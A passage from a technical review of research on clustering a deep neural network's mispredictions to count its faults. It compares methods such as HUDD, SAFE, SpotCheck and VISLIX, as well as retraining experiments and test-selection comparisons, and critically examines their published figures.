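Even when the grouping is reasonable, the number of faults can remain uncertain. SAFE produces one cluster of images in which the driver's head position hides the right eye and another in which it hides the left. Attaoui and colleagues prefer to keep them separate because the training set may lack images of one kind but not the other. An engineer who thinks of both as "one eye hidden" would count one fault. The count can also depend on MinPts. Ten mispredicted images that show an eye in an unusual position form a cluster if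 MinPts is 10 or less, but become noise points if it is higher. The researchers consider a higher value unlikely because SAFE derives it from the data. However, SAFE set MinPts to 9 for head poses, and at that value a fault with only five images could be missed.

### From clusters to a fault count

HUDD and SAFE gave engineers groups of images to look at, and a superfluous group cost them only a few minutes. Aghababaeyan and colleagues used the number of groups as a measurement, so that they could compare test sets by the faults they reveal. Their results for six pairs of dataset and network were:

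| Dataset and network | Test mispredictions | Training mispredictions | Test noise points | Clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits), LeNet-5 | 1,215 | 8,055 | 58 | 85 |
| MNIST, LeNet-1 | 1,542 | 9,754 | 72 | 137 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothes), LeNet-4 | 1,157 | 5,636 | 101 | 141 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photos), 12-layer network | 1,707 | 1,173 | 56 | 187 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet20 | 1,384 | 2,191 | 78 | 177 |
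| SVHN (house numbers), LeNet-5 | 3,009 | 151 | 213 | 147 |

The SVHN network made the most test mispredictions, but both CIFAR-10 networks have more clusters. Dividing the test mispredictions by the number of clusters gives about 20 per cluster for SVHN, 14 for LeNet-5 on MNIST and 9 for the 12-layer network on CIFAR-10. These ratios are misleading because the clusters also contain mispredicted training images. Including those raises the ratios to about 21 for SVHN, 109 for LeNet-5 and 15 for the 12-layer network, so LeNet-5 has by far the most mispredictions per cluster of the three.

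Networks with more test mispredictions tend to have more clusters (a rank correlation of 0.49), but the pattern reverses when all mispredictions are counted (−0.89). Six networks on four datasets are too few to establish either pattern. The negative correlation may mostly reflect the images, since digits on a plain background vary less than photographs and may form fewer clusters regardless of the network.

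A cluster can consist entirely of training images, so the 85 MNIST clusters do not mean that the 1,215 test mispredictions reveal 85 faults. The count also applies to one trained network, not to its design in general. Zhang and colleagues tested another LeNet-5 on the same 10,000 MNIST images, and it mispredicted only about 132 of them (98.68% accuracy).

### Counting pairs of labels instead

The simpler method, counting distinct pairs of true and predicted labels, needs no feature extractor or settings, so two testers with the same outputs always get the same count. *Learning-Based Testing for Deep Learning* (Rahman and Eisty, 2025) still used it to measure the variety of faults that selected tests expose.

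This method can put mispredictions from several clusters into one group. A network that classifies a driver's eyes as open or closed can confuse only two pairs of labels, yet HUDD found 14 clusters for it and SAFE a median of 26. Five of the six networks in the table above have more clusters than the 90 pairs that ten classes allow. With 187 clusters, at least one pair must occur in three or more of them. Some clusters may share a single fault, but the eye network probably has more than two faults.

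The opposite error occurs in HUDD's gaze clusters. One cluster contains images of eyes looking straight ahead, a direction for which the network had no class. The network labels some of them "top centre" and others "top left", so a single cause produces several label pairs. Fahmy and colleagues also found "top centre" errors in another cluster, where the gaze is close to the boundary with "top right". If a "top centre" error from each cluster has the same true label, the pair method counts the two as one fault even though they need different repairs. More training images may help with the boundary, but the missing direction needs a new output class.

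Aghababaeyan and colleagues added the labels to the image features, which is a compromise. Mispredictions with the same confusion can still fall into different clusters if their images differ enough, and very similar images can share a cluster despite having different confusions. How often each happens depends on the weight of the labels relative to the 512 image features.

### Text and Android apps

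In principle, the procedure works for any input that software can turn into a list of numbers. Zhang and colleagues applied it to networks that judge whether film reviews are positive and to networks that detect malicious Android apps. For the reviews, they replaced the image network with RoBERTa, a language model. For the apps, they took features from the first hidden layer of DeepDrebin, a malware detector. Because DeepDrebin was also one of the networks under test, this approach is closer to HUDD than to SAFE.

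To find the best combination, they changed one step at a time and averaged the scores over all the networks for each kind of data:

| Combination | Silhouette | DBCV |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews: RoBERTa, UMAP, DBSCAN | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| with BERT instead of RoBERTa | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| with PCA instead of UMAP | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| with HDBSCAN instead of DBSCAN | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Apps: DeepDrebin, UMAP, DBSCAN | 0.83 | 0.91 |
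| with PCA instead of UMAP | 0.06 | −0.47 |
| with HDBSCAN instead of DBSCAN | 0.56 | 0.32 |

BERT and RoBERTa are closely related language models, yet swapping one for the other turned well-separated clusters into almost none. The reviews and the networks' mistakes were the same in both cases, so the difference came from the feature extractor. The search was also narrow. Three feature extractors, three ways of reducing dimensions and four clustering algorithms give 36 possible combinations for the reviews, and changing one step at a time covers eight of them. BERT might have done better with another clustering algorithm.

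For images, they adopted ResNet-50, UMAP and DBSCAN, the combination that Attaoui and colleagues had found best among 99. It scored an average of 0.69 on the digits but only 0.47 on images for a steering network. Some of the 99 combinations used K-means, which requires the number of clusters in advance. The researchers tried values from 5 to 35, so combinations with K-means could not estimate more than 35 faults for any network.

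### Describing clusters in words

A cluster is of little use to an engineer who can't see what its images have in common. Recent work uses language models to describe what the images share, and calls such a group of errors a "slice". *HiBug2* (2025) distinguishes methods that form the groups first and describe them afterwards from methods that tag every image with attributes, such as the weather or the time of day, and then look for combinations with many errors. Tagging gives each group a readable description from the start, but the tags can be wrong, and just twenty yes-or-no attributes allow about a million combinations.

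*VISLIX* (Yan, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) applied the first approach to object detectors. It clustered individual errors, meaning false detections and missed objects, because a detector can make several errors in one image. For each error, it extracted features from the object and from a surrounding area twice as large, then applied UMAP and HDBSCAN. A vision-language model, which answers questions about pictures, then generated a description of each error. A text model generated up to ten rounds of follow-up questions for the vision-language model and summarised the answers for the whole cluster.

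Their car detector made 395 errors, which formed 13 clusters. Their person detector made about seven times as many errors (2,874) but had less than twice as many clusters (24). Experts in driver assistance who tried the tool could name a plausible cause for many of the clusters, such as cars at airports and cars hidden by motorcycles. Some of the errors were in the labels rather than the network. One expert found cars that the network had detected correctly but the person labelling the images had missed.

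On a map of the person detector's errors, one expert also noticed a dense patch of images of people with horses that HDBSCAN had not made into a cluster. Another typed in a query about cars in snow, adjusted a similarity slider and created a new group of 13 errors. When users can add groups, the total depends partly on what they think to look for. A different method, ConceptSlicer, searches for combinations of predefined objects and found nine groups for the same car detector. After Yan and colleagues removed inconsistent groups and merged duplicates, three remained, all of which matched clusters in the earlier set of 13 clusters.

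A fluent description can also be wrong. According to the summary of one cluster from a dog detector, the network had mistaken towels and pillows for parts of dogs, but most descriptions of the individual errors had correctly noted that it had detected only part of the dog. The tool used LLaVA and GPT-3.5, and newer models would probably make fewer such mistakes. Even an accurate description of what the images share doesn't prove that the shared feature caused the errors.

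*GH-ESD* (2025) combines the two approaches. A language model proposes possible failure patterns from general knowledge and descriptions of image regions, and a vision-language model checks them against specific regions. This could find a pattern with too few examples to form a dense cluster, if the language model proposes it. The paper also includes a collection of real errors by object detectors and a segmentation model, which experts grouped by hand so that researchers can compare automatic groupings with human ones.

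## Controlled experiments: does one cluster correspond to one fault?

Nobody has a true list of an ordinary trained network's faults to check the clusters against. Some researchers therefore introduce known causes of error and check whether the clusters match them. Others retrain a network on part of one cluster and see which errors disappear.

### Images altered in known ways

Attaoui and colleagues altered images to make six automotive networks fail, then tried to recover the causes with 99 combinations of feature extractor, dimension reduction and clustering algorithm. Four of the networks estimate gaze direction, head pose, steering angle and the positions of other cars. Of the other two, one classifies eyes as open or closed, and one classifies who or what is on a car's back seat. The researchers started with test images that a network had processed correctly, so the alteration must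 have triggered the error. They added noise or blur, darkened the image, or shrank it inside a black border. They also drew a hand, a face mask, sunglasses or eyeglasses on the driver, or put an object such as a washing machine on the back seat.

Each alteration is a failure scenario. Not every alteration suits every network, so head pose had eight scenarios, the back seat had five and each of the other networks had four, for a total of 29. Within a network, every scenario had the same number of images (between 20 and 90), and the researchers added an equally large batch of ordinary mispredictions.

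They scored the clusters on purity and coverage. If a cluster $C$ has $|C|$ images, of which $C_f$ belong to scenario $f$, its purity is

$$P_C = \max_f \frac{C_f}{|C|}.$$

A cluster of 17 dark images and 3 blurred ones has a purity of 85%. Clusters without any altered images don't count, because nobody knows their cause. Coverage is the share of scenarios, such as darkness or blur, that make up at least 90% of some cluster. The first cluster therefore covers neither scenario. A cluster of nine dark images and one blurred image covers darkness, even if all the other dark images are outside it.

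Three combinations exceeded 90% on both measures. All three took features from an off-the-shelf image network, reduced them with UMAP and clustered them with DBSCAN. The one that Attaoui and colleagues recommend, which uses VGG-16, had an average purity of 94.3% and covered 28 of the 29 scenarios.

Real causes of error are not equally common, so the researchers also built 60 sets of images in which the frequencies varied at random. They called a scenario infrequent if it made up less than 18% of its set, which was the median. The recommended combination covered every frequent scenario but only 85% of the infrequent ones. It covered more than 90% of those that made up between 5% and 20% of the images, but no combination did well below 5%. A test with more images might cover some of these rarer scenarios, since DBSCAN needs a minimum number of images close together, not a minimum share of the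 total. Even so, a fault that causes one misprediction in 300, like the missed pedestrians in the earlier example, would be far below 5%.

### Six clusters for one cause

A combination can score perfectly on purity and coverage while splitting each scenario over many clusters. Attaoui and colleagues measured this splitting with the redundancy ratio, the number of clusters divided by the number of scenarios they cover. The table gives their results for the eight best combinations. The last two columns come from the experiment with varying frequencies.

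| Combination | Clusters | Scenarios covered (of 29) | Redundancy ratio | Coverage, frequent | Coverage, infrequent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, UMAP, DBSCAN (recommended) | 174 | 28 | 6.21 | 100% | 85% |
| ResNet-50, UMAP, DBSCAN | 179 | 27 | 6.63 | 98% | 71% |
| Inception-V3, UMAP, DBSCAN | 161 | 29 | 5.55 | 99% | 82% |
| Xception, UMAP, DBSCAN | 97 | 25 | 3.88 | 98% | 73% |
| ResNet-50, HDBSCAN | 284 | 24 | 11.83 | 86% | 66% |
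| VGG-16, K-means | 19 | 17 | 1.12 | 86% | 51% |
| VGG-16, UMAP, K-means | 24 | 20 | 1.20 | 87% | 46% |
| ResNet-50, UMAP, K-means | 18 | 15 | 1.20 | 77% | 34% |

A tester who counted each cluster as one cause would report 174 causes with the recommended combination and 284 with HDBSCAN, when there were only 29. The K-means combinations come closer, with 18 to 24 clusters, but they cover only 52% to 69% of the scenarios. The total can be close to correct even when a method misses many scenarios, because splitting other scenarios into several clusters makes up the difference. For example, a method that missed 14 scenarios and spread the other 15 over 29 clusters would get the total right.

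The amount of splitting also differs between networks. The networks for gaze, eyes, steering and car positions all had the same four planted scenarios (noise, blur, darkness and shrinking), and the recommended combination made 26, 13, 37 and 13 clusters for them, respectively. It made only eight clusters for the back-seat network, which had five scenarios, and 77 for the head-pose network, which had eight. Part of the difference may come from how much the images vary within a scenario. For example, a dark picture of a face turned left doesn't look much like a dark picture of a face turned right. The head-pose network distinguishes nine poses, and nine poses times eight scenarios gives 72, close to the 77 clusters, though that may be a coincidence.

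Redundancy distorts a count of faults, but Attaoui and colleagues don't regard it as a serious problem for engineers, who can play the images of a cluster as a short animation and immediately see what they share.

Some of the extra clusters may be correct, since one alteration can expose several weaknesses in a network. The combinations that used heatmaps or autoencoders (networks that learn to compress and rebuild images) had a median purity of 65%, against 80% for those that used off-the-shelf image features. Attaoui and colleagues explain that a network may react differently to a blurred face with a shadow on the mouth and one with a shadow on the eyes, so the heatmaps put them in different clusters. They treat this as a limitation of heatmaps, but if the network errs on the two faces for different reasons, the heatmap clusters match its faults more closely than the label "blur" does.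 The experiment can't show whether the reasons differ, because it judges clusters by what the researchers did to the images. It also favours general image features, since an effect such as blur or darkness changes the whole picture.

For the three networks with suitable simulated images, the researchers repeated the comparison on ordinary mispredictions. They made educated guesses about which conditions had caused these mispredictions, such as a gaze close to the border between two classes or a head turned fully to one side. The recommended combination covered all these conditions with an average purity of 87%, and a heatmap combination had the highest purity, at 92%. This test was easier in one respect, because a cluster counted as covering its most common condition even if that condition made up less than 90% of its images.

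### Weaknesses planted in the network

Other researchers look for "blindspots" or "slices", which are sets of inputs that people can describe in words and on which a network does much worse than elsewhere. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) describes SpotCheck, a framework that plants blindspots in the networks themselves. SpotCheck generates pictures of simple shapes and trains a network to tell whether a picture contains a square. For chosen types of picture, such as those with both a square and a circle, it mislabels the training examples, so the network learns to get those pictures wrong. The researchers checked that the networks were about 99% accurate outside the planted blindspots and almost always wrong inside them, so they had a complete list of each network's weaknesses.

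They trained 100 networks with one to three blindspots each and ran four discovery methods on them, allowing each method up to ten groups. A group belonged to a blindspot if at least 80% of its images came from there. A blindspot counted as found if the groups belonging to it contained at least 80% of its images between them. This is stricter than the coverage rule of Attaoui and colleagues, under which one small, pure cluster is enough. The researchers then planted blindspots such as "elephants with people" in networks that look for animals in photographs, and lowered both thresholds to 50%:

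| Method | Blindspots found, synthetic pictures | Blindspots found, photographs |
|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 48% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 38% |
| Barlow | 43% | 9% |

The best method missed more than half of the blindspots in photographs, even with the lower thresholds. These figures exclude 25 of the 90 networks because they hadn't learned all the intended blindspots. The remaining networks may also have had natural weaknesses that took up some of the ten groups.

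All four methods found a smaller share of the blindspots in networks with three blindspots than in networks with one. A driving network may well have more than three. Many of the failures on the synthetic pictures came from merging several blindspots into one group, which makes the count too low. Attaoui and colleagues found the opposite with DBSCAN, which had no limit of ten groups and could divide one scenario into dozens of clusters. So whether the count is too low or too high depends partly on the method and its settings. Plumb and colleagues tuned the settings on 20 extra networks whose blindspots they knew, which a tester of a real network can't do. Two settings of Spotlight that performed almost equally well on average differed markedly in which kinds of blindspots they found.

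Mislabelling creates weaknesses artificially, and Plumb and colleagues leave open whether natural weaknesses behave the same way. A network with a planted blindspot fails on nearly every picture in it, whereas a network with a natural weakness on dark bends may still steer correctly on most of them.

Partial weaknesses also make groups of errors easy to misread. Plumb and colleagues give the example of a network that correctly classifies 90% of pictures of zebras with people. A method that returns only the other 10% makes it look as if the network always fails on such pictures. Any cluster made entirely of mispredictions gives this impression. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023), an evaluation with human users, found that even when a description fitted most images in a group, the network did not necessarily do badly on all images of that kind. Different users also formed different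 hypotheses from the same group. In an earlier user study by Attaoui and colleagues, people could identify the cause of the errors from five images per cluster. The results are compatible if people easily recognise what the images share but can't tell from the images alone whether it caused the errors.

### Scores that ignore the number of groups

Newer studies mostly measure whether a method finds the known slices and not whether it returns the right number of groups. *GH-ESD* gives a reason. People can describe errors at different levels of detail, so one true slice may correspond to several groups, or several slices to one group, and the share of slices found depends on how researchers match the two. The paper therefore uses Precision@10, and so does *CB-SLICE* (2026). For $t$ true slices $S_i^*$ and discovered groups $S_j$, it is

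$$\text{Precision@10} = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\max_j P_{10}(S_i^*, S_j),$$

where $P_{10}$ is the share of a group's ten most typical images that belong to the slice. Each true slice thus gets the score of its best match. Suppose a network has two true slices, one method returns two perfect groups, and another returns the same two plus 18 fragments of them. Both methods score 100%. *CB-SLICE* also reports how much of the matched group belongs to the true slice, which penalises merged slices but not surplus groups. For four of the methods it compares, it chooses between 2 and 20 groups by Silhouette score, so they could never return one group for each of 50 weaknesses.

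The ranking of methods isn't stable either. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) compared four methods on dcbench, a public collection of 886 test problems with known slices. The slices come from misleading correlations, rare kinds of image or wrong labels. The paper's own method ranked first and PlaneSpot usually ranked last, behind Domino and Spotlight, although PlaneSpot had beaten both on SpotCheck. One possible reason is that each dcbench network has only one planted weakness, as Plumb and colleagues point out.

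*Error Discovery by Clustering Influence Embeddings* (2023) uses both benchmarks to test grouping predictions by which training examples influenced them. This is closer to grouping by shared cause than visual similarity is. Two dark bends that look different could be grouped together if the same training examples had contributed to errors on both.

### Retraining on part of one cluster

Retraining experiments need no planted cause, so researchers can run them on ordinary mispredictions. In the first ones, researchers aimed to repair the network. Engineers give new images to SAFE, a tool by Attaoui and colleagues, which selects those that resemble any existing cluster. The engineers then label the selected images and retrain the network on them and the original training set. Accuracy improved by up to 35%. The clusters were evidently useful for choosing images, but the new images came from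 all clusters at once, so the experiment couldn't show whether different clusters had different causes.

Aghababaeyan and colleagues therefore retrained on one cluster at a time. They added a random 85% of the cluster's images to the original training set, retrained the network, and tested it on the remaining 15% and on all other clusters. The original network had mispredicted every one of these images, so its accuracy on them was zero. The researchers did this five times for each of the ten largest clusters of their two CIFAR-10 networks. The ranges in brackets show how the results varied between the ten clusters:

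| Network | Accuracy on the rest of the same cluster | Accuracy on the other clusters |
|---|---|---|
| 12-layer network | 66.6% (55–80%) | 27.7% (27.1–28.6%) |
| ResNet20 | 69.0% (56.5–78.4%) | 29.8% (28–31%) |

The ten published results for the 12-layer network actually average 64.6%, but the difference is too small to matter. Aghababaeyan and colleagues conclude that images in the same cluster tend to share a fault and that different clusters tend to have distinct faults.

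Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with three randomly chosen clusters from one network for each of four kinds of data. They report improvements in accuracy:

| Data | Rest of the same cluster | Average | Other clusters | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 72%, 67%, 61% | 67% | 21%, 22%, 20% | 21% |
| Steering angles (Udacity) | 75%, 99%, 88% | 87% | 19%, 18%, 20% | 19% |
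| Android apps (AndroZoo) | 71%, 86%, 85% | 81% | 26%, 28%, 42% | 32% |
| Film reviews (IMDb) | 83%, 56%, 98% | 79% | 12%, 23%, 13% | 16% |

The steering figures are hard to interpret because elsewhere in the paper, "accuracy" for steering is 1 minus the root-mean-square error, so 87% may not mean that the network corrected 87% of the images. But for all four kinds of data, retraining on a cluster improved results much more on that cluster than on the others, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that "each cluster represents a unique fault". The third Android cluster fits this conclusion poorly. Retraining on it improved accuracy on the other clusters by 42%, compared with 26% and 28% for retraining on the first two, so it may share a cause with some of the other clusters.

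Like Aghababaeyan and colleagues, they found common patterns when they plotted the feature values within clusters. That is weak evidence of a shared cause, because the algorithm had grouped the inputs by those features.

### Errors that retraining corrects anyway

Retraining on one cluster also corrected many errors in the others. Aghababaeyan and colleagues suggest that repairing one fault may partly repair related ones. If so, the size of the effect should vary by cluster, because some faults will have more related faults than others. But for the 12-layer network, it stayed between 27.1% and 28.6% whichever of the ten clusters they used. This suggests that the effect comes from something all the retraining runs have in common.

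Chance is one possible explanation. Training usually involves random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples, so two runs on the same data will mispredict slightly different sets of images. Suppose a network mispredicts 700 test images in every run and each of another 2,000 in half of all runs. One run then produces about 1,700 mispredictions, roughly as many as the 12-layer network made on its test images. Retraining the network on exactly the same data would correct about 500 of these (29%) and introduce about 500 new ones, so overall accuracy would stay about the same. The test by Aghababaeyan and colleagues covers only images the original network mispredicted, so it would count the 500 corrections but not the 500 new errors.

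The numbers in this example are invented, and the effect would be smaller if retraining continued from the existing weights. A retraining run without any cluster images would measure the effect directly, but neither study reports one. If that run corrected 28% of the old errors, the images from one cluster would have contributed almost nothing to the improvement in the others, which would strengthen the case for distinct faults. The clusters would look much less separate if it corrected only 5%, because most of the improvement in the other clusters would then come from the added images.

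About 40% of the 12-layer network's mispredictions came from the training set, which the researchers reused in full for retraining. The retrained network had therefore probably seen some of the images in the 15% meant to be held out. The same is true of the other clusters, so the overlap inflates both figures and is unlikely to explain the gap between them.

### What the gap can't show

Even a perfect baseline would leave the number of faults uncertain. The 12-layer network had 187 clusters, so each figure for the "other clusters" is an average over 186 of them. Suppose every fault is split over six clusters, about the ratio that Attaoui and colleagues found with planted causes. Retraining on one cluster might then correct 67% of the images in the other five clusters from the same fault and 27.5% in the remaining 181. The average would be 28.6%, only about one percentage point higher than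 the 27.5% expected if no other cluster shared the fault. The average would also be similar for each of the ten clusters, so none would stand out. The published averages are therefore compatible with both 187 faults and about 31.

A table of results for every pair of clusters would be more informative. If retraining on cluster A corrects as much of cluster B as of A, and vice versa, the two probably share a fault. Aghababaeyan and colleagues tested each retrained network on all the other clusters, so they had some of these results, but they published only the averages.

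The figures for the same cluster have the opposite weakness, because they can't show whether a cluster merges two faults. Suppose a cluster contains 30 images from each of two faults. A random 85% will include about 25 from each, so retraining can repair both, and results on the held-out images will improve just as they would with a single fault. Merging was a common cause of failure on the SpotCheck networks.

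The choice of clusters also limits these experiments. Aghababaeyan and colleagues used only the ten largest of their 187 clusters, and the largest are the least likely to be fragments or chance groupings. They had little choice, since their clusters contained about 15 images on average, and 15% of an average cluster gives only two images for testing. Even a cluster four times that size gives only nine. Zhang and colleagues chose at random, which avoids the bias towards large clusters, but three clusters can't represent a whole network.

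The most serious objection is that retraining on some images usually helps with similar images, whatever caused the errors. Suppose a network misreads all dark faces because of a single gap in its training data, and the clustering algorithm separates those turned left from those turned right. Retraining on dark faces turned left will probably help most with other dark faces turned left, which would look like evidence for two faults even though there is only one.

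Labels can have the same effect. Because Aghababaeyan and colleagues clustered partly by label, one cluster may consist mainly of images of cats that the network misclassified as dogs. Adding dozens of these images, all labelled "cat", to the training data makes the network more likely to classify similar images as cats, whether fur colour, background or pose caused the original errors.

Retraining can also harm a network in ways that neither test would show, since accuracy on the tested images starts at zero and can't fall. Plumb and colleagues cite research in which repairing one blindspot often made a network worse on others.

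Other retraining experiments by Zhang and colleagues offer an indirect check. The researchers used 15 methods to choose small sets of test inputs, retrained networks on each set and measured accuracy on the remaining inputs. If each cluster were a separate, repairable fault, retraining on sets that expose more clusters should generally improve accuracy more. In the 22 classification settings, the method that exposed the most clusters (10.2 on average) selects inputs unlike the training data. Retraining on its choices lowered accuracy by 0.28% on average. The largest average improvement, 4.37%, came from a method that selects inputs that produce varied neuron activity and exposed only about two clusters. The first method's average loss depends heavily on two collections of newer Android apps, for which accuracy fell by 23% and 28%. Without them, it would have gained about 2.2%, still well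 below the second method's average. The two methods differ in more than the number of clusters they expose, so this is only weak evidence against equating clusters with faults.

### The missing control

To separate the effects of similarity from those of a shared cause, researchers would need to retrain networks on single clusters of errors whose cause they know. For example, they could leave all dark images out of a training set, divide the resulting mispredictions into compact groups, such as faces turned left and faces turned right, and retrain on part of one group. Both groups would have the same cause, so if the network corrected 67% of the group it was retrained on and 28% of the other, the gap in the published experiments would not be evidence of distinct faults. If it corrected both groups about equally, the published gap would be much harder to explain by similarity alone.

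Researchers could also run the reverse test, creating two faults that affect similar-looking images and checking whether retraining on one leaves the other in place. SpotCheck would need a small change for either experiment, because its original training set contains the wrong labels and reusing it would teach the network the same errors again. No published experiment appears to have combined planted faults with retraining on single clusters.

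The nearest result is in an appendix to *HiBug2*, where repairing one error slice also improved overlapping slices. *HiBug2* concludes that slices are not distinct bugs. Some of that improvement is expected, because the slices are combinations of tags and one image can belong to several. For example, a picture of a small, partly hidden dog can belong to the slices for "small", "partly hidden" and both tags together. The paper also reports about 500 "distinct error slices" for CLIP, a widely used model that links images and text, but by its own finding these are not 500 separate faults.

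## Comparisons of test sets: do more mispredictions mean more faults found?

Inputs for a DNN are easy to record, but a tester can't tell whether the network mispredicted one until someone labels it with the right answer. A tester who can label only 200 inputs may use a selection method, a program that picks the 200 it scores as most useful. Researchers rank these methods either by how many mispredictions the selected inputs reveal or by how many fault clusters those mispredictions fall into. If both counts gave the same ranking, testers could choose a method by its misprediction count and ignore the clusters.

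Comparing test sets is less demanding than counting faults. If clustering splits every fault into about six pieces, all the cluster counts will be too high, but the ranking of the methods may still be right. The ranking is less reliable if clustering splits some faults into many more pieces than others.

### Fifteen methods in thirty settings

The largest comparison comes from Zhang and colleagues, who ran 15 selection methods in 30 settings. Each setting pairs a network with a test set of handwritten digits, steering images, film reviews or Android apps. In about half of the settings, the researchers altered the test set, for example by adding noisy images or newer apps or changing how common each class was. Every method picked 50, 100, 150 and 200 inputs, and the published figures are averages over these four selection sizes, so a method that picked only mispredictions would score 125.

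The methods select inputs by very different criteria. Gini picks inputs for which the network divides its probability among several classes. DSA (distance-based surprise adequacy) picks inputs whose neuron activations are far from those of training examples in their own class, relative to other classes. DAT (distribution-aware test selection) picks inputs the network is uncertain about from those that resemble the training data, and random inputs from the rest. Neuron coverage picks inputs that together activate as many neurons as possible.

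For film reviews and the simplest of the four review networks, the two counts disagree sharply:

| Method | Mispredictions | Clusters |
|---|---|---|
| DSA | 123 | 2 |
| Gini | 68.5 | 2 |
| DAT | 34.5 | 7.5 |
| Random choice | 21.25 | 4 |
| Neuron coverage | 7 | 2.5 |

DSA found almost six times as many mispredictions as random selection but half as many clusters. Across all 15 methods, the rank correlation between the two counts is −0.05, so the number of mispredictions does not help predict the number of clusters.

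DSA was in the statistically best group for mispredictions in 21 of the 22 classification settings, but for clusters in only 12. In nine settings (all eight with reviews and one with adversarial digits), one method found the most mispredictions and another found the most clusters. On the adversarial digits, all 125 inputs that DSA picked were mispredicted, and they fell into 6.75 clusters on average. Gini found slightly fewer mispredictions (118.25) but more clusters (16.5).

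In the other 13 classification settings, the method with the most mispredictions also had the most clusters or tied for the most. When the researchers mixed the digits with images from a second collection, EMNIST, the rank correlation between the two counts was 0.94. The number of classes can't be the whole explanation, because DSA had the most mispredictions and the most clusters on the Android networks, which have only two classes, like the review networks.

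The steering results also support using the misprediction count as a proxy for faults. Only ten of the methods work on steering networks, because the other five need class probabilities. Neuron coverage was in the best group in six of the eight settings by either count. For one of the networks on unaltered images, the rank correlation between the two counts is 0.95. The top method differs between the counts in one setting, a test set with extra sharp turns, where neuron coverage found the most mispredictions (61.5) but random choice found slightly more clusters (11.2 against 10.6).

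### Clusters within a small selection

A tester can count the clusters in a selection either by clustering all known mispredictions once and counting how many of those clusters the selection hits, or by clustering the selected mispredictions afresh each time. Zhang and colleagues don't specify which they did. The choice matters with so few inputs, because a fault that causes only one or two of the selected mispredictions has too few points to form a cluster in a fresh clustering.

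An extra experiment with larger budgets suggests that the mispredictions were clustered anew each time. For one review network, random selection found 18 mispredictions in 3.75 clusters at the usual budgets. With 500 to 1,000 inputs, it found 109 mispredictions but only 2.83 clusters. If the clusters had been fixed in advance, a larger random sample would hit at least as many of them on average. The drop could be chance if there were only three or four clusters, but DAT found 16.7 in the same experiment.

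Fresh clustering would also explain why the misprediction and cluster counts agree so well on steering. With adversarial images, the ten methods found between 54 and 122 mispredictions, yet all of them averaged between 4.9 and 5.9 per cluster. If the network had a fixed list of faults, a method that found twice as many mispredictions should hit the same faults more often, and the ratio should rise. A nearly constant ratio is more typical of an algorithm that cuts any small, scattered set of points into groups of about five. The cluster count would then be roughly the misprediction count divided by five, and both counts would rank the methods similarly however many faults the network had. Alternatively, the network may have so many faults that even 122 mispredictions rarely repeat one. Clustering random subsets of the same mispredictions together with the full set would help to separate the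 two explanations.

The steering counts have another weakness. At the lowest of the eleven error thresholds, zero degrees, the clusters contain almost every selected image, so they partly reflect how varied the images are, regardless of how well the network handled them.

The small number of inputs doesn't explain DSA's two clusters on the reviews, because DSA also found 125 mispredictions on one set of Android apps, and these formed 17.5 clusters. Merging is a more likely source of error. DBSCAN, the clustering algorithm used here, joins two groups when new points fill the gap between them. In the earlier example of images on a line, the clusters were at positions 0 to 2 and 5 to 7, and two more mispredictions at positions 3 and 4 would turn them into one. A method that finds many mispredictions can therefore have fewer clusters than one that finds a sparse sample of the same faults. Merging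 doesn't explain everything, however. At the larger budgets, DAT found more mispredictions than random choice (193 against 109) and still had about six times as many clusters.

Some of the published cluster figures are wrong. For one Android network, a method averaged 0.25 mispredictions but 14.75 clusters, although each misprediction can belong to only one cluster. On noisy steering images, the same method averaged −0.75 clusters, possibly because the program always subtracts one for the noise points and so returns −1 for a selection without mispredictions. Two of the eight review settings have identical cluster figures for all 15 methods, even though the mispredictions differ, so at least one of the two rows is probably a copying error. These problems don't affect the misprediction counts, and the contrast between DSA and DAT appears in several other review settings, but the exact cluster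 figures are less reliable than the misprediction figures.

### Diversity and neuron coverage

In 2021, Aghababaeyan and colleagues avoided the problem of fresh clustering by clustering all mispredictions once. They drew random test sets and checked which measurable properties of a set correlated with the number of clusters it hit. A set hit a cluster if it contained at least one image from that cluster. For each of six pairs of dataset and network, they drew 60 sets of each of five sizes, from 100 to 1,000 images.

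One property was geometric diversity. If *V* is a table with one row of image features per image, the diversity of the set is

$$G = \det(VV^{T}),$$

the squared volume of the shape that the rows span. For two images whose feature vectors have length 1 and lie at an angle θ, this equals sin²θ, which is 1 if the vectors are perpendicular and 0 if they are identical. A set with many near-duplicates therefore scores close to zero.

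Geometric diversity correlated positively with the number of clusters, and the correlation was statistically significant in all 30 combinations of network, dataset and size. The researchers also tried seven measures of neuron coverage and related properties, and found a significant positive correlation in only 18 of the 210 combinations. One of the seven, a coverage measure based on DSA, showed none in its 30 combinations. The researchers conclude that testers who want to find many faults should choose diverse inputs and not rely on coverage. Neuron coverage did much better in the steering experiments of Zhang and colleagues, but those used a regression task in which cluster counts closely followed misprediction counts.

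The correlations for diversity are weak. For four of the six pairs, they lie between 0.25 and 0.39 and average 0.31, so diversity accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in rank. They also vary surprisingly little. With 60 test sets per correlation, chance alone should give the estimates a standard deviation of about 0.12, but theirs is about 0.04. If the true correlation were 0.31 everywhere and each estimate came from fresh test sets, about a third of the results should not have been statistically significant, but all of them were.

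Geometric diversity may also have an unfair advantage over neuron coverage. It is calculated from the features of VGG-16, the image network that also supplied most of the features for the clustering, so a set spread out in that feature space might hit more clusters whatever the faults are. Aghababaeyan and colleagues recognised a related risk and clustered the whole test set, including correctly classified images. For the two networks they checked, sets that hit more of these general clusters did not hit significantly more fault clusters. This weakens the objection, although the check didn't directly involve the diversity score.

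The researchers report that neither diversity nor coverage correlated significantly with the misprediction rate, and they suspect that redundant mispredictions hid the relationship. This is the most relevant result for the misprediction count, but it comes from preliminary experiments that they left out of the paper, so readers can't compare the two sets of correlations.

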